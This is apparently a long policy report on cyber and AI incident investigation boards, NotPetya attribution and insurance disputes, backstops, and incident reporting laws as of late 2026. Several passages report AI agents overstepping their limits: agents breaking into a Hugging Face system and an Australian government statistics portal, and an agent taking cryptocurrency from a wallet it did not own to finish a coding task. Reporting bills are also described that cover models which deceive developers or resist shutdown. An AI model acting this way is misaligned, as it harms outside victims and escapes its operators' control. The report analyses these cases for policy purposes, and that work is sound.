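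The Board's review was not the only reason Microsoft changed its security practices. Microsoft had started its security programme in November 2023, while the review was under way, and in January 2024 it discovered that Russian spies had been reading its executives' email. The evidence of improvement comes mostly from Microsoft itself, and in July 2025 Chinese groups broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software that its first patch had not fully closed. Still, Microsoft's new handling of keys addresses the exact failure the Board described.

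Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, which weakens the case that the Board needed one. But the government was among the victims and is one of Microsoft's largest customers, so refusing would have been expensive. A company with few federal contracts would have less to lose by refusing.

### An unfinished fourth case

The Cyber Safety Review Board began to examine the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telephone companies in December 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, which stopped the review. The department said it wanted to avoid wasting resources. It could dismiss the Board's members by letter because Biden had created the Board by executive order and no law protected it.

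A law would have helped, but its protection would have been limited. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice chairman, more than a year before his term ended, but the agency kept its staff, budget and open cases. Full-time investigators funded by Congress probably protect an agency against a change of president better than fixed terms for its leaders do.

### Objections to the comparison with aviation

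Some people doubted the model before the Board existed. Jim Langevin, then a Democratic congressman who specialised in cyber policy, questioned whether it would work in an unregulated field and preferred to analyse data from many incidents together, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The article also quotes a critic who thought the timelines alone made a "cyber NTSB" almost impossible.

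The objection about time is the weakest. The NTSB usually takes one to two years to investigate a major accident. The Board published its Log4j report seven months after the flaw became public, and its Microsoft report about ten months after the State Department raised the alarm. Neither report could have stopped the original attack, just as an air-accident report can't prevent the accident it investigates. When the danger continues, the NTSB issues early findings. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB took less than six weeks to recommend restrictions on the helicopter route, and the FAA imposed them within days.

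Langevin's point is harder to answer. The FAA can order every American airline to replace a part that the NTSB finds dangerous, but no one can order every company to replace a piece of software. CISA can instruct civilian federal agencies to do so, and the government can refuse to buy from a careless supplier, but neither power would have fixed Log4j in a private company's warehouse system. The Board was most effective when its findings concerned a single company that could lose customers.

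Aircraft crashes are also fewer and harder to hide than cyber intrusions, which a company may never disclose or even detect. The difference in number is smaller than it looks, because more than a thousand civil aircraft, most of them small, crash or suffer serious damage in the United States in a typical year. The NTSB investigates most of these briefly and saves its large teams for the few that could teach something new. A cyber board could do the same, but it would need mandatory reports to learn of enough incidents.

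Unlike a faulty cargo door, an intruder can also react to what investigators publish. Explaining how spies got in may help other attackers, and explaining how victims caught them may help the spies hide. Some of the evidence will be secret too. Wheeler wanted to keep classified material out of investigations, partly because requiring security clearances would shrink an already small pool of investigators. Excluding it would have been difficult in the Microsoft and Salt Typhoon cases, where intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the attackers.

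The Board's findings about Microsoft, though, did not depend much on who the intruders were. Any company should retire old keys, whoever wants to steal them. Investigators can publish such findings in full without revealing detection methods. Wheeler's complaint that "the cybersecurity community has an oral tradition, at best" applies only to defenders, as the spread of Artex and similar tools suggests that attackers already share what works.

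### When the developer holds the records

Air-accident investigators depend on flight recorders, which the law requires airlines to carry, but the recordings can be lost. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours, and nobody stopped it in time, so it recorded over the conversation investigators wanted. Boeing also had no paperwork for the job in which workers left out the panel's bolts.

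AI incidents make the same problem worse, because the victim sees only some network traffic and the developer holds the rest of the evidence. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI itself learned of this only in August. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI let small research organisations examine their models, but the companies set the scope and length of the work.

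Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, said in a September statement that the public was getting the details piecemeal and that "we cannot depend on companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". The companies did reveal most of the known cases themselves, which is a reason to be careful with any arrangement that punishes candour. But prompt disclosure does not ensure an accurate explanation. Microsoft disclosed its intrusion promptly, and its explanation was still wrong for months.

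Investigators can rerun an AI incident, unlike a crash, if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, its settings and a copy of the test environment. They can run the same task hundreds of times to see how often the agent breaks out, then change one thing, such as a blocked login or an ambiguous instruction, and see whether the behaviour stops. These tests are much better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which may not match what caused the action. They also partly settle whether the model or careless testing was to blame.

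If attackers used an open-weight model, no developer would have logs to subpoena, and investigators would have to study the victims' networks, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did. A board for AI-enabled attacks would therefore need intrusion specialists as well as people who understand models.

### The boards proposed in 2026

Markey's bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations closely modelled on the NTSB. It would examine break-ins by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Its staff would include engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. It would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault.

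Senator Mark Warner, who called for cyber investigation panels after SolarWinds, has since proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), the board would work out how to test whether a model has dangerous capabilities and write recommended practices for developers, but it would not investigate incidents. Every member would need a top-secret clearance, the requirement Wheeler warned against.

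The same bill provides for a separate, voluntary database of AI incidents. NIST would identify the causes of each incident it considered for the database, including how people had deployed and operated the system. It would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, but would have no power to check what the developer told it. Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors.

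The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, which came into force in February 2025, already provides for reviews of serious incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reviews an incident if the European Commission or the network of national officials who manage cyber crises asks it to and the country concerned approves. It then reports on causes and lessons, but publishes a version only with that country's agreement. ENISA has to rely on cooperation for its evidence.

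| Feature | NTSB | Homeland Security's 2023 draft | Markey's board | Warner's AI Risk Board | EU mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Independent agency | Homeland Security | Would coordinate with the Commerce Secretary | NIST, in the Commerce Department | ENISA |
| Members | Five, at most three from one party | Up to 20, split between officials and outsiders | Five, at most three from one party | Officials from five agencies and departments, plus outside experts | No standing members |
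| Who appoints them | President, with Senate approval | Secretary of Homeland Security | President, with Senate approval | Agency heads and the Commerce Secretary | Not applicable |
| Term | Five years | Two years for outsiders, renewable | Five years | Up to three years, renewable once | Not applicable |
| Subject | Transport accidents | Cyber incidents, threats and flaws | Break-ins by AI agents, including near misses | Dangerous abilities of AI models | Significant and large-scale cyber incidents |
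| Power to compel evidence | Yes | Yes, if federal members vote for it | Yes | Not among its duties | No |
| People from industry | Help investigators, but do not write the analysis | Members | Not members by right | Members | ENISA consults them |

In November a bipartisan group proposed another board, which would review both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. Combining cyber and AI in one board is sensible because investigators often cannot tell at the start whether attackers used AI. A board limited to AI would have to argue about its jurisdiction before it could collect evidence. A combined board might also look at failures like the November outages, where nobody knew at first whether there had been an attack.

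Markey's bill is stronger on evidence than the other proposals, but its scope may be too narrow. Hugging Face is not a federal agency, so a board could investigate the July break-in only by treating the company as part of critical infrastructure or the episode as a near miss for something larger. The Australian portal would probably fall outside the bill's scope. It would be simpler to cover any unauthorised agent action that reaches a system outside the developer's control, and let the board choose which cases to investigate fully.

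### What a board for AI incidents would need

A subpoena is useless if the records no longer exist. AI developers change their models every few months and may delete logs because they are so large, so a company's duty to preserve evidence should start when it learns of an incident, rather than when an investigative board opens a case.

The board should choose its own cases by published criteria, because the SolarWinds review was dropped when someone else chose them. It should have full-time investigators, helped by the developer's engineers, as Boeing's engineers help investigate crashes of its planes. Staff from rival companies should answer questions but not vote on the findings. Agencies and developers should have to respond publicly to the board's recommendations within 90 days. This requirement would cost almost nothing, and without it nobody can tell which recommendations had any effect.

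Someone has to look for patterns in near misses. After the midair collision in Washington, the NTSB found more than 15,000 occasions since 2021 on which airliners and helicopters had come too close to each other near the airport. The FAA had the data and had not acted on it. AI developers probably have similar records of agents that tried and failed to get out of a test environment.

Early findings matter more for AI than for aircraft, because a report that takes a year may describe a model nobody uses any more. A board could publish the facts within about a month, as the NTSB normally does, and take longer to determine the causes.

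Congress is unlikely to create any of these boards before it changes hands in January. Johnson reports that House Democrats signalled at the 2 December hearing that they intend to investigate AI companies. As committee chairs, they will be able to issue subpoenas. Congressional investigations can be thorough, but they end when the majority that started them loses control, and witnesses facing hostile questions in public have good reason to say little. A president could also appoint a new review board by order within weeks, but it would have all the old one's weaknesses.

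The Hugging Face break-in would make a good first case for whichever body is set up first, because it involves one developer, a victim that went public, and records that existed in July. Anyone could write to OpenAI now and ask it to keep those records, without waiting for a new law.

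## Naming the attacker and paying for the losses

A review board can explain how intruders got into a network without establishing who they were. A government that wants to punish them needs an attribution, a finding about who carried out the attack. After NotPetya, some insurers needed one too, because they refused to pay for damage they said a foreign state had caused. Governments agreed within eight months that Russia was to blame, but this did little to discourage the attackers, and two of the largest victims spent years in court with their insurers.

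### An attack on Ukraine that spread worldwide

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence, the GRU, released NotPetya through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes. It spread abroad because foreign companies with a Ukrainian subsidiary ran the same program on machines connected to the rest of their networks, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. NotPetya moved between machines using EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April.

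Microsoft had already released a patch against EternalBlue, but patching most of a network was not enough. Once NotPetya was on one unpatched machine, it could take an administrator's password from that machine's memory and use it to log in to patched ones. It then displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files because the program did not keep track of the codes that would have unlocked them.

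After the NotPetya attack, the Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Its staff worked by hand in the meantime, and it moved only about 20 percent less cargo than usual. Workers used paper at its terminals in New York and New Jersey, where computers, phones and gates had stopped. The recovery also needed luck. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported that NotPetya had wiped every copy of the directory of Maersk's users and their access rights except one in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the attack.

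NotPetya cost Maersk about $300 million. Crosignani and colleagues identified eight listed companies, including Merck, FedEx and Mondelez, that it hit directly and whose reported costs total about $1.8 billion. They conservatively estimate that these companies' customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times the direct losses. The damage fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers, and the researchers found no significant effect on those customers' own customers. The affected customers drew on bank credit at higher interest rates and kept up their investment and hiring.

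Afterwards, the affected customers were more likely to find a second supplier and to drop the one that had failed them. Home Depot's shoppers had not punished it for losing their card numbers, but a business whose deliveries stop has a stronger reason to leave.

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost, about $10 billion, came from the White House, and Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed it to Greenberg. The study's two figures add up to about $9 billion and leave out Ukrainian firms, hospitals and private companies, so $10 billion may be too low.

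### Three years to the first EU sanctions

The CIA had concluded by November 2017 that the GRU was responsible, according to the *Washington Post*. Britain, the United States and several allies announced the official finding three months later in coordinated statements.

| Response to NotPetya | Date | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Allied governments publicly blame Russia | February 2018 | Eight months |
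| US Treasury sanctions Russian intelligence agencies and officers | March 2018 | Nine months |
| EU adopts a sanctions regime for cyberattacks | May 2019 | 23 months |
| EU lists the GRU unit responsible | July 2020 | 37 months |
| US prosecutors indict six GRU officers | October 2020 | 40 months |

The EU regime allows member states to freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks and to ban the people from travelling to the EU. Every member government has to agree to each listing. The first list named six people and three organisations and also covered Chinese and North Korean operations. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the American indictment mostly limits where the six officers can travel.

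There is little evidence that any of this deterred the GRU. In October 2019 its hackers took thousands of Georgian websites offline. An hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off Ukrainian users and remote control of thousands of German wind turbines. Britain and its allies blamed Russia again. The pressure also hasn't kept Russian agencies from adopting new tools. Ilves and Rogers's *Ukraine Combats AI Cyberattacks* (2026) describes hackers tied to the FSB security service or the Russian General Staff sending AI agents into Ukrainian networks, where the agents move from machine to machine and report back to human operators. The article attributes a 2,500 percent rise in low-severity attacks in the first half of 2026 to AI. That figure depends heavily on what the defenders count as an attack, but it is not a sign of restraint.

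Since NotPetya, no state has released a worm that did comparable damage around the world, and the programs Russia used to wipe Ukrainian computers in 2022 mostly stayed in Ukraine. This is some evidence for deterrence, since the diplomatic consequences may have made the GRU more careful. But NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which may have been reason enough for caution, and few leaked tools have been as powerful as EternalBlue. Because such attacks are very rare, nine years without another is also what one would expect if sanctions had no effect.

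Public attribution is still useful because other potential victims learn from it whose methods to study. But it also helped the insurers of NotPetya's victims argue that the damage was an act of war.

### Merck, Mondelez and the meaning of "hostile"

Merck, the American drug company, had property policies that covered all risks except those they specifically excluded, such as "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion (Liberatore, 2023, *NotPetya Triggers War Exclusion, Insurers Tell NJ Panel*). Its insurers argued in court that the exclusion was meant to apply to any kind of attack by a state. They relied on a consultant who had found that the attackers "very likely" worked for Russia (Simpson Thacher, 2023, *New Jersey Appellate Court Affirms That War Exclusion Does Not Bar Coverage*).

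By the time of the appeal, the insurers had conceded that "warlike" might not fit and were asking the judges to read "hostile" as broadly as possible (Carrier Management, 2024). The appeal court refused in May 2023, saying this would stretch the word "to its outer limit", and allowed Merck to pursue $699 million in disputed cover from eight insurers (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The judges held that the exclusion required some link to military action, so attributing NotPetya to Russia did not help the insurers.

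New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear a further appeal, but Merck and its insurers settled on confidential terms in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Mondelez, the food company, sued Zurich in 2018 for refusing a $100 million claim on similar grounds, and they also settled confidentially, in 2022. As a result, no American state's highest court has decided how an old war exclusion applies to a cyberattack.

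### New exclusions at Lloyd's

Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusion. Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks, required its members to exclude state-backed attacks from cyber policies that start or renew after 31 March 2023. The exclusion must cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. Policies must also say how the insurer and the customer will decide which state was responsible, and whether computers outside the affected country are still covered. The rule on computers outside the affected country would have decided Merck's claim, because most of its damaged machines were far from Ukraine.

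The change made policies clearer for insurers and their customers, but it did not give anyone a reason to improve their security. A company cannot choose whether its attacker works for a state, and the precautions that would have limited the damage from NotPetya, such as separating the Ukrainian office from the rest of the network, are the same whether or not it does. The exclusion moves the worst losses from insurers to their customers without changing the probability of an attack.

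Insurers answer that they could not pay for such an event, because a worm, unlike a factory fire, can hit thousands of policyholders on the same day. In September 2026 the reinsurer Swiss Re, which sells insurance to insurers, and the London School of Economics argued that "extreme cyber accumulation" is by definition too large for private companies to carry, according to Hinton's *Swiss Re* (2026). The size of the market supports this. American cyber policies brought in about $9.46 billion in premiums in 2025 (Hinton 2026, *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*). Merck's claim would have used up about a seventh of that, and NotPetya's total cost would have used up all of it.

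The argument justifies limiting what insurers cover, but not basing that limit on the attacker's nationality, since a criminal's worm could cost just as much. Insurers were not struggling with ordinary claims either. Claims rose 20 percent in 2025, but insurers paid out only 53 cents for each dollar of premium, and American prices had fallen for eight quarters in a row by early 2026. Insurers have done more for security when they had to pay claims. After the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021, many refused to cover companies that did not use a second identity check at login.

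### A government backstop

If private insurers cannot carry the largest losses, governments could carry part of them. The United States already does this for terrorism. Terrorism insurance almost disappeared after the attacks of September 2001, so in 2002 Congress promised to share the losses. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) sets out the terms. The government pays only if the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of its relevant premiums from the year before. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to $100 billion a year for the whole programme.

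Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in such premiums owes $500 million in claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $300 million, for a total of $260 million, and the Treasury pays the other $240 million. The government has never paid, because no Treasury Secretary has certified an attack.

The programme could in theory cover a cyberattack, but GAO concluded in 2025 that few attacks would qualify. According to Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, the act must be violent or dangerous, the attacker must have meant to coerce the population or influence the government, and the damage must occur in a covered location. NotPetya shows the difficulty, since it was disguised as ransomware and aimed at another country. GAO therefore suggested that any scheme for cyber losses should be separate, with clearer triggers. It also wanted security requirements or incentives,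 because companies that expect the government to pay have less reason to protect themselves.

Work on a federal backstop for cyber insurance has moved slowly. An earlier GAO report gave loss estimates for one severe incident that ranged from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, which is not much help in setting a budget (Leader's Edge, *Backstopping Losses*). The Treasury and CISA began a joint assessment in June 2022, and by November 2023 the Treasury had reached a "tentative conclusion" that a backstop should cover only catastrophic losses (Claims Journal, *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk*). The two agencies started designing it in 2024, as the Federal Insurance Office (2024) told an advisory committee. In June 2025 the research organisation RAND was still arguing that the limits of the private market justified "exploring the options", and it recommended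 that the government collect data on incidents first (Livesay 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*).

Congress had an opening in 2026, when it took up the renewal of the terrorism programme, which expires at the end of 2027. The House passed a bill in June, and on 28 September the Senate passed a different one that would extend the programme to 2034 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren supported the renewal but listed cyber among its unfinished business (Recamara, *Warren backs TRIA renewal but flags cyber and NBCR as unfinished business*, 2026). Black October began three days after the Senate vote. Under Kingdon's theory, this would be a missed window, because the legislation came just before the event that might have given the proposal its supporters.

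A separate cyber scheme should not depend on the attacker's motive, as the terrorism programme does, or on the attacker's nationality, as the Lloyd's exclusion does. It could pay when insured losses across many companies exceed a fixed sum and an independent body, such as the Cyber Monitoring Centre, confirms that they came from one event. Companies would qualify only if they had taken a few precautions that an insurer can verify, such as using a second identity check and keeping backups offline. The backstop would then give companies a reason to prepare, which the Lloyd's exclusion does not.

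### Attackers who share a tool

Insurers will find it harder to apply exclusions for state-backed attacks when the attackers use AI. Investigators often recognise a group by the programs it writes and the habits of its operators. Artex and similar frameworks remove much of this evidence, because a Chinese intelligence contractor and a teenager can run the same software and leave much the same traces.

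In 2025, Anthropic could attribute attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group partly because the attackers used its service, which left records of their accounts and instructions. Attribution may therefore become easier when attackers use a commercial model and harder when they run an open-weight one, so a state that wants to hide its role will avoid commercial models.

If a grocery chain claims for food spoiled in the autumn's refrigeration attacks, its insurer might cite the suspicions about Russia or Iran, but American courts generally make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies. The chain would probably win, although Merck's experience suggests that it could wait years for the money. Early model clauses for the London market relied mainly on whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had attributed the attack. Under such clauses, ministers could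 cause their own companies to lose their insurance by naming the attacker.

Most of Black October would not meet the Lloyd's definition anyway. Vapor Panda has links to a state, but its spying on 200 organisations did not stop any country from functioning. A wave of separate break-ins, each too small to trigger the exclusion, leaves insurers with the accumulated losses they wrote the exclusion to avoid. They can still raise prices or cap what they pay each customer, which would at least treat victims of different attackers alike.

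### When nobody ordered the attack

When an AI agent breaks into a system without instructions, there may be a company to sue but no person who intended the harm. Lake describes an OpenAI research agent that took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own to pay the fees needed to finish a coding task. The coins were on a test network and worth almost nothing. If they had been real, their owner could reasonably have asked OpenAI for the money back, since an agent has no money of its own and no legal standing.

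A court in a larger case would probably ask whether the company had been careless. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a judge might consider whether OpenAI should have foreseen that models with their safeguards turned down would get out. The victim would need the developer's records to prove carelessness, which is one reason to make developers report such incidents. American courts also often refuse to let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, so Hugging Face's customers might get nothing even if Hugging Face won. That limit matters because customers can bear much of the harm, as they did after NotPetya, when they bore most of the estimated loss.

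Courts have decided very little of this. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ruled that Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The closest case to an agent entering a system uninvited is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that the customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's and ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out, but an appeals court put the order on hold. Because Perplexity's customers had asked for the agent's help, the case offers little guidance on agents that enter a system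 without anyone asking them to.

Lawsuits over generative AI have so far mostly concerned how developers built their models. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined 249 of these lawsuits for RAND in 2026 and found that 150 were about intellectual property or training. Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026) summarises their report, which also sorts insurers by how they treat losses from AI.

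| Position on AI losses | Examples |
|---|---|
| Exclude them | Standard optional clauses, available since January 2026, for injury, property damage and advertising harm from generative AI; a much broader exclusion from Berkley |
| Cover some of them expressly | Munich Re, for underperforming models and harmful content; Coalition, for AI-related security failures and deepfake payment fraud |
| Say nothing | Most insurers |

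For a victim, policies that don't mention AI may be the best available, since an ordinary cyber policy usually covers a break-in whoever or whatever carried it out. The victim's insurer could then try to recover the money from the developer, whose own cover is less certain. Berkley's exclusion applies to any use or development of AI, so a developer with that clause would have to pay a victim itself. RAND warns that leaving AI unmentioned in a policy makes disputes more likely, and the long argument over "hostile" shows what can happen when a clause predates the kind of event it is applied to.

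Insurers themselves are unsure how to classify AI losses. Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) reports that AXA XL named four kinds in September 2026: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. AXA XL said such losses "may not fall neatly into one category of risk." Its list did not include an AI agent breaking into a stranger's network. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers make money by selling cover, but customers would have the same complaint.

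The law professors Abraham and Sharkey are less worried. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that existing liability policies cover much of the harm from AI without mentioning it, and that explicit AI coverage will grow as cyber insurance did. Their figure for American cyber insurance, $16.6 billion, is well above the regulators' $9.46 billion, but the growth they describe is real. Their prediction is plausible for everyday losses such as bad advice or a leaked file. The growth of cyber insurance is less reassuring about catastrophes, because insurers were excluding the largest attacks while the market grew.

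Anthropic's share-sale filing is more pessimistic than the professors are. The company warns investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and discloses that it has promised to cover certain losses for some customers without limit, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). If the losses also exceeded what the company could pay, the victims would bear the rest.

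Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act, passed that year and later amended, requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, so each has a financial interest in how carefully the others work. The same arrangement could suit the few companies that test the most capable models, and it would pay victims without a long argument over who was careless. It would not help the victims of someone using an open-weight model, because the attacker would not be paying into the fund. A backstop that pays regardless of who the attacker was would protect those victims better.

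## Getting incidents reported in time

Investigators, insurers and courts can act only on incidents they know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, and 84 days passed before anyone at the agency that runs the portal read about it. Legislators in the United States and Europe have set deadlines of one to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, but most of the 84 days passed before any of these deadlines would have started.

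### The choices behind a deadline

A reporting deadline is the time a law allows between learning of an incident and telling the authorities. Legislators argue most about how long it should be, but other choices matter as much, such as who has to report. Most cyber laws require the victim to report. Victims usually know when their files have been locked, but they may see an AI agent's unauthorised action only as a burst of odd traffic, so the requirement works badly for those incidents.

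The law also has to define what triggers a report. Harm is the easiest trigger to define, but it leaves out every near miss. A duty to report every attempt would produce more reports than the receiving office could read. Some triggers also let the company decide when the deadline starts running. American listed companies, for example, must tell investors about a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is serious.

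Companies can report an incident to a regulator, to a security agency that helps victims, or directly to the victim. They are less candid with a body that can fine them, so the law should specify whether the recipient may use a report as evidence against them. It should also specify who else sees the report, because other companies need the technical details to protect themselves and the public needs to know which developer was involved to judge its conduct.

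### The 2015 law on sharing threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that choose to share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, with each other or with the government, but it doesn't require any company to report anything. Nobody can sue companies for sharing as the Act sets out, and regulators may not punish them based on what they shared. Before sharing, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

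The Department of Homeland Security runs an automated system for exchanging these signs. Its inspector general found in 2024 that the number passing through the system had fallen by 93 percent in two years, partly because one large contributor had stopped sending them. Companies also exchange warnings privately, and nobody counts those, but the fall suggests that the Act removed an obstacle to sharing without giving anyone much reason to share.

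Congress wrote the Act to last ten years. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it six weeks later. Since then Congress has extended it only for short periods, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to renew the protections until 2035.

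There are no public figures on how much sharing stopped during the lapse. The short extensions are also a problem, because a company signing a sharing agreement today cannot tell whether its protection will last as long as the agreement. The planned AI-ISAC, the exchange for warnings about AI, would depend on the same protections. It is unclear whether they cover the most useful thing an AI developer could share, the transcript of an agent's instructions and reasoning, because the Act was written with server addresses and malicious code in mind.

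### The 2022 law on reporting attacks

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, ten months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. Regulators may not bring a case based solely on a report, and reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If a company does not report, CISA can subpoena it, and the information it then provides has much less protection.

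None of this binds anyone until CISA issues a rule saying which organisations and incidents the law covers. Congress allowed two years for a proposal and another 18 months for the final version. CISA published the proposal in April 2024, so the final rule was due in October 2025. The department moved its target to May 2026 and missed that too.

In early 2024 Change Healthcare's owner paid a ransomware gang $22 million, and its chief executive confirmed the sum to senators about two months later. The time Congress had allowed for writing the reporting rule had not yet run out. With a rule in force, CISA would have known of the payment within a day and could have warned other health companies that the gang had just been paid.

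Because of the delay to May 2026, CISA missed seven months of reports that could have served as a baseline. After the next delay, there was still no official count when the autumn wave arrived. The best measure of October's surge is therefore a Reuters survey of 16 firms that counted different things. With compulsory reports, CISA might have seen in the first week whether attacks had really doubled and which industries were hit hardest.

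The delays also gave CISA time to reconsider the rule's scope. CISA estimated that its draft would cover more than 300,000 organisations and cost $2.6 billion over 11 years, and industry groups complained that it reached far beyond critical infrastructure. A narrower rule might work better, especially at an agency that has lost a third of its staff. But CISA could have issued a rule in 2025 that covered only the largest operators, and widened it later.

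### Duties written for AI developers

The newer laws require the company that makes the model to report incidents. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader AI safety bill. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and legislators later brought it closer to California's law. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay." A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta refused.

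| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US incident-reporting law, 2022 | Substantial incident at a critical infrastructure operator; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours | CISA | Waiting for its rule |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency services office | In force since January 2026 |
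| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incident involving the model | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | In force since August 2025 |

California's reporting deadline applies to "critical safety incidents", of which there are three kinds. The first is a death or injury after someone steals a model's files or the developer loses control of the model. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The third is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of such a catastrophe. An agent that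 quietly copies a stranger's files would usually fall outside all three.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has also introduced a reporting bill. According to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as risky would have seven days to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary, who would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the gravest cases. Developers would have to report, among other things, models that resist shutdown, stolen model files, and abilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. They could send a first account and correct it later.

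Reporting under H.R. 9333 would be voluntary. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (June 2026), offered by Representative Deborah Ross, directs NIST to support the reporting of AI flaws and to build or adapt a national database for them. It defines flaws as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone meant harm or suffered any. That covers near misses, which California's law mostly leaves out. But the text sets no reporting deadline and gives no legal protection to companies that report. For actual incidents, NIST would only bring people together to *consider* a voluntary process, and it would have three years to report to Congress.

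### The Services Australia break-in

OpenAI had asked an experimental model how much government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The company never meant to release the model and was running it without its full set of safeguards. The model had trouble finding the figures. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of messages tabled in the Australian parliament, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme.

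The table gives Australian dates. It also shows when each developer deadline would have expired if the clock had started on 12 August, by which time OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. The dates in italics are hypothetical, since none of these rules clearly applied.

| Date in 2026 | Event or deadline | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
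| 12 August | OpenAI has an internal record of the incident | 54 |
| *15 August* | *New York's 72 hours expire* | 57 |
| *17 August* | *EU code's five days expire* | 59 |
| *19 August* | *Seven days in Moran's bill expire* | 61 |
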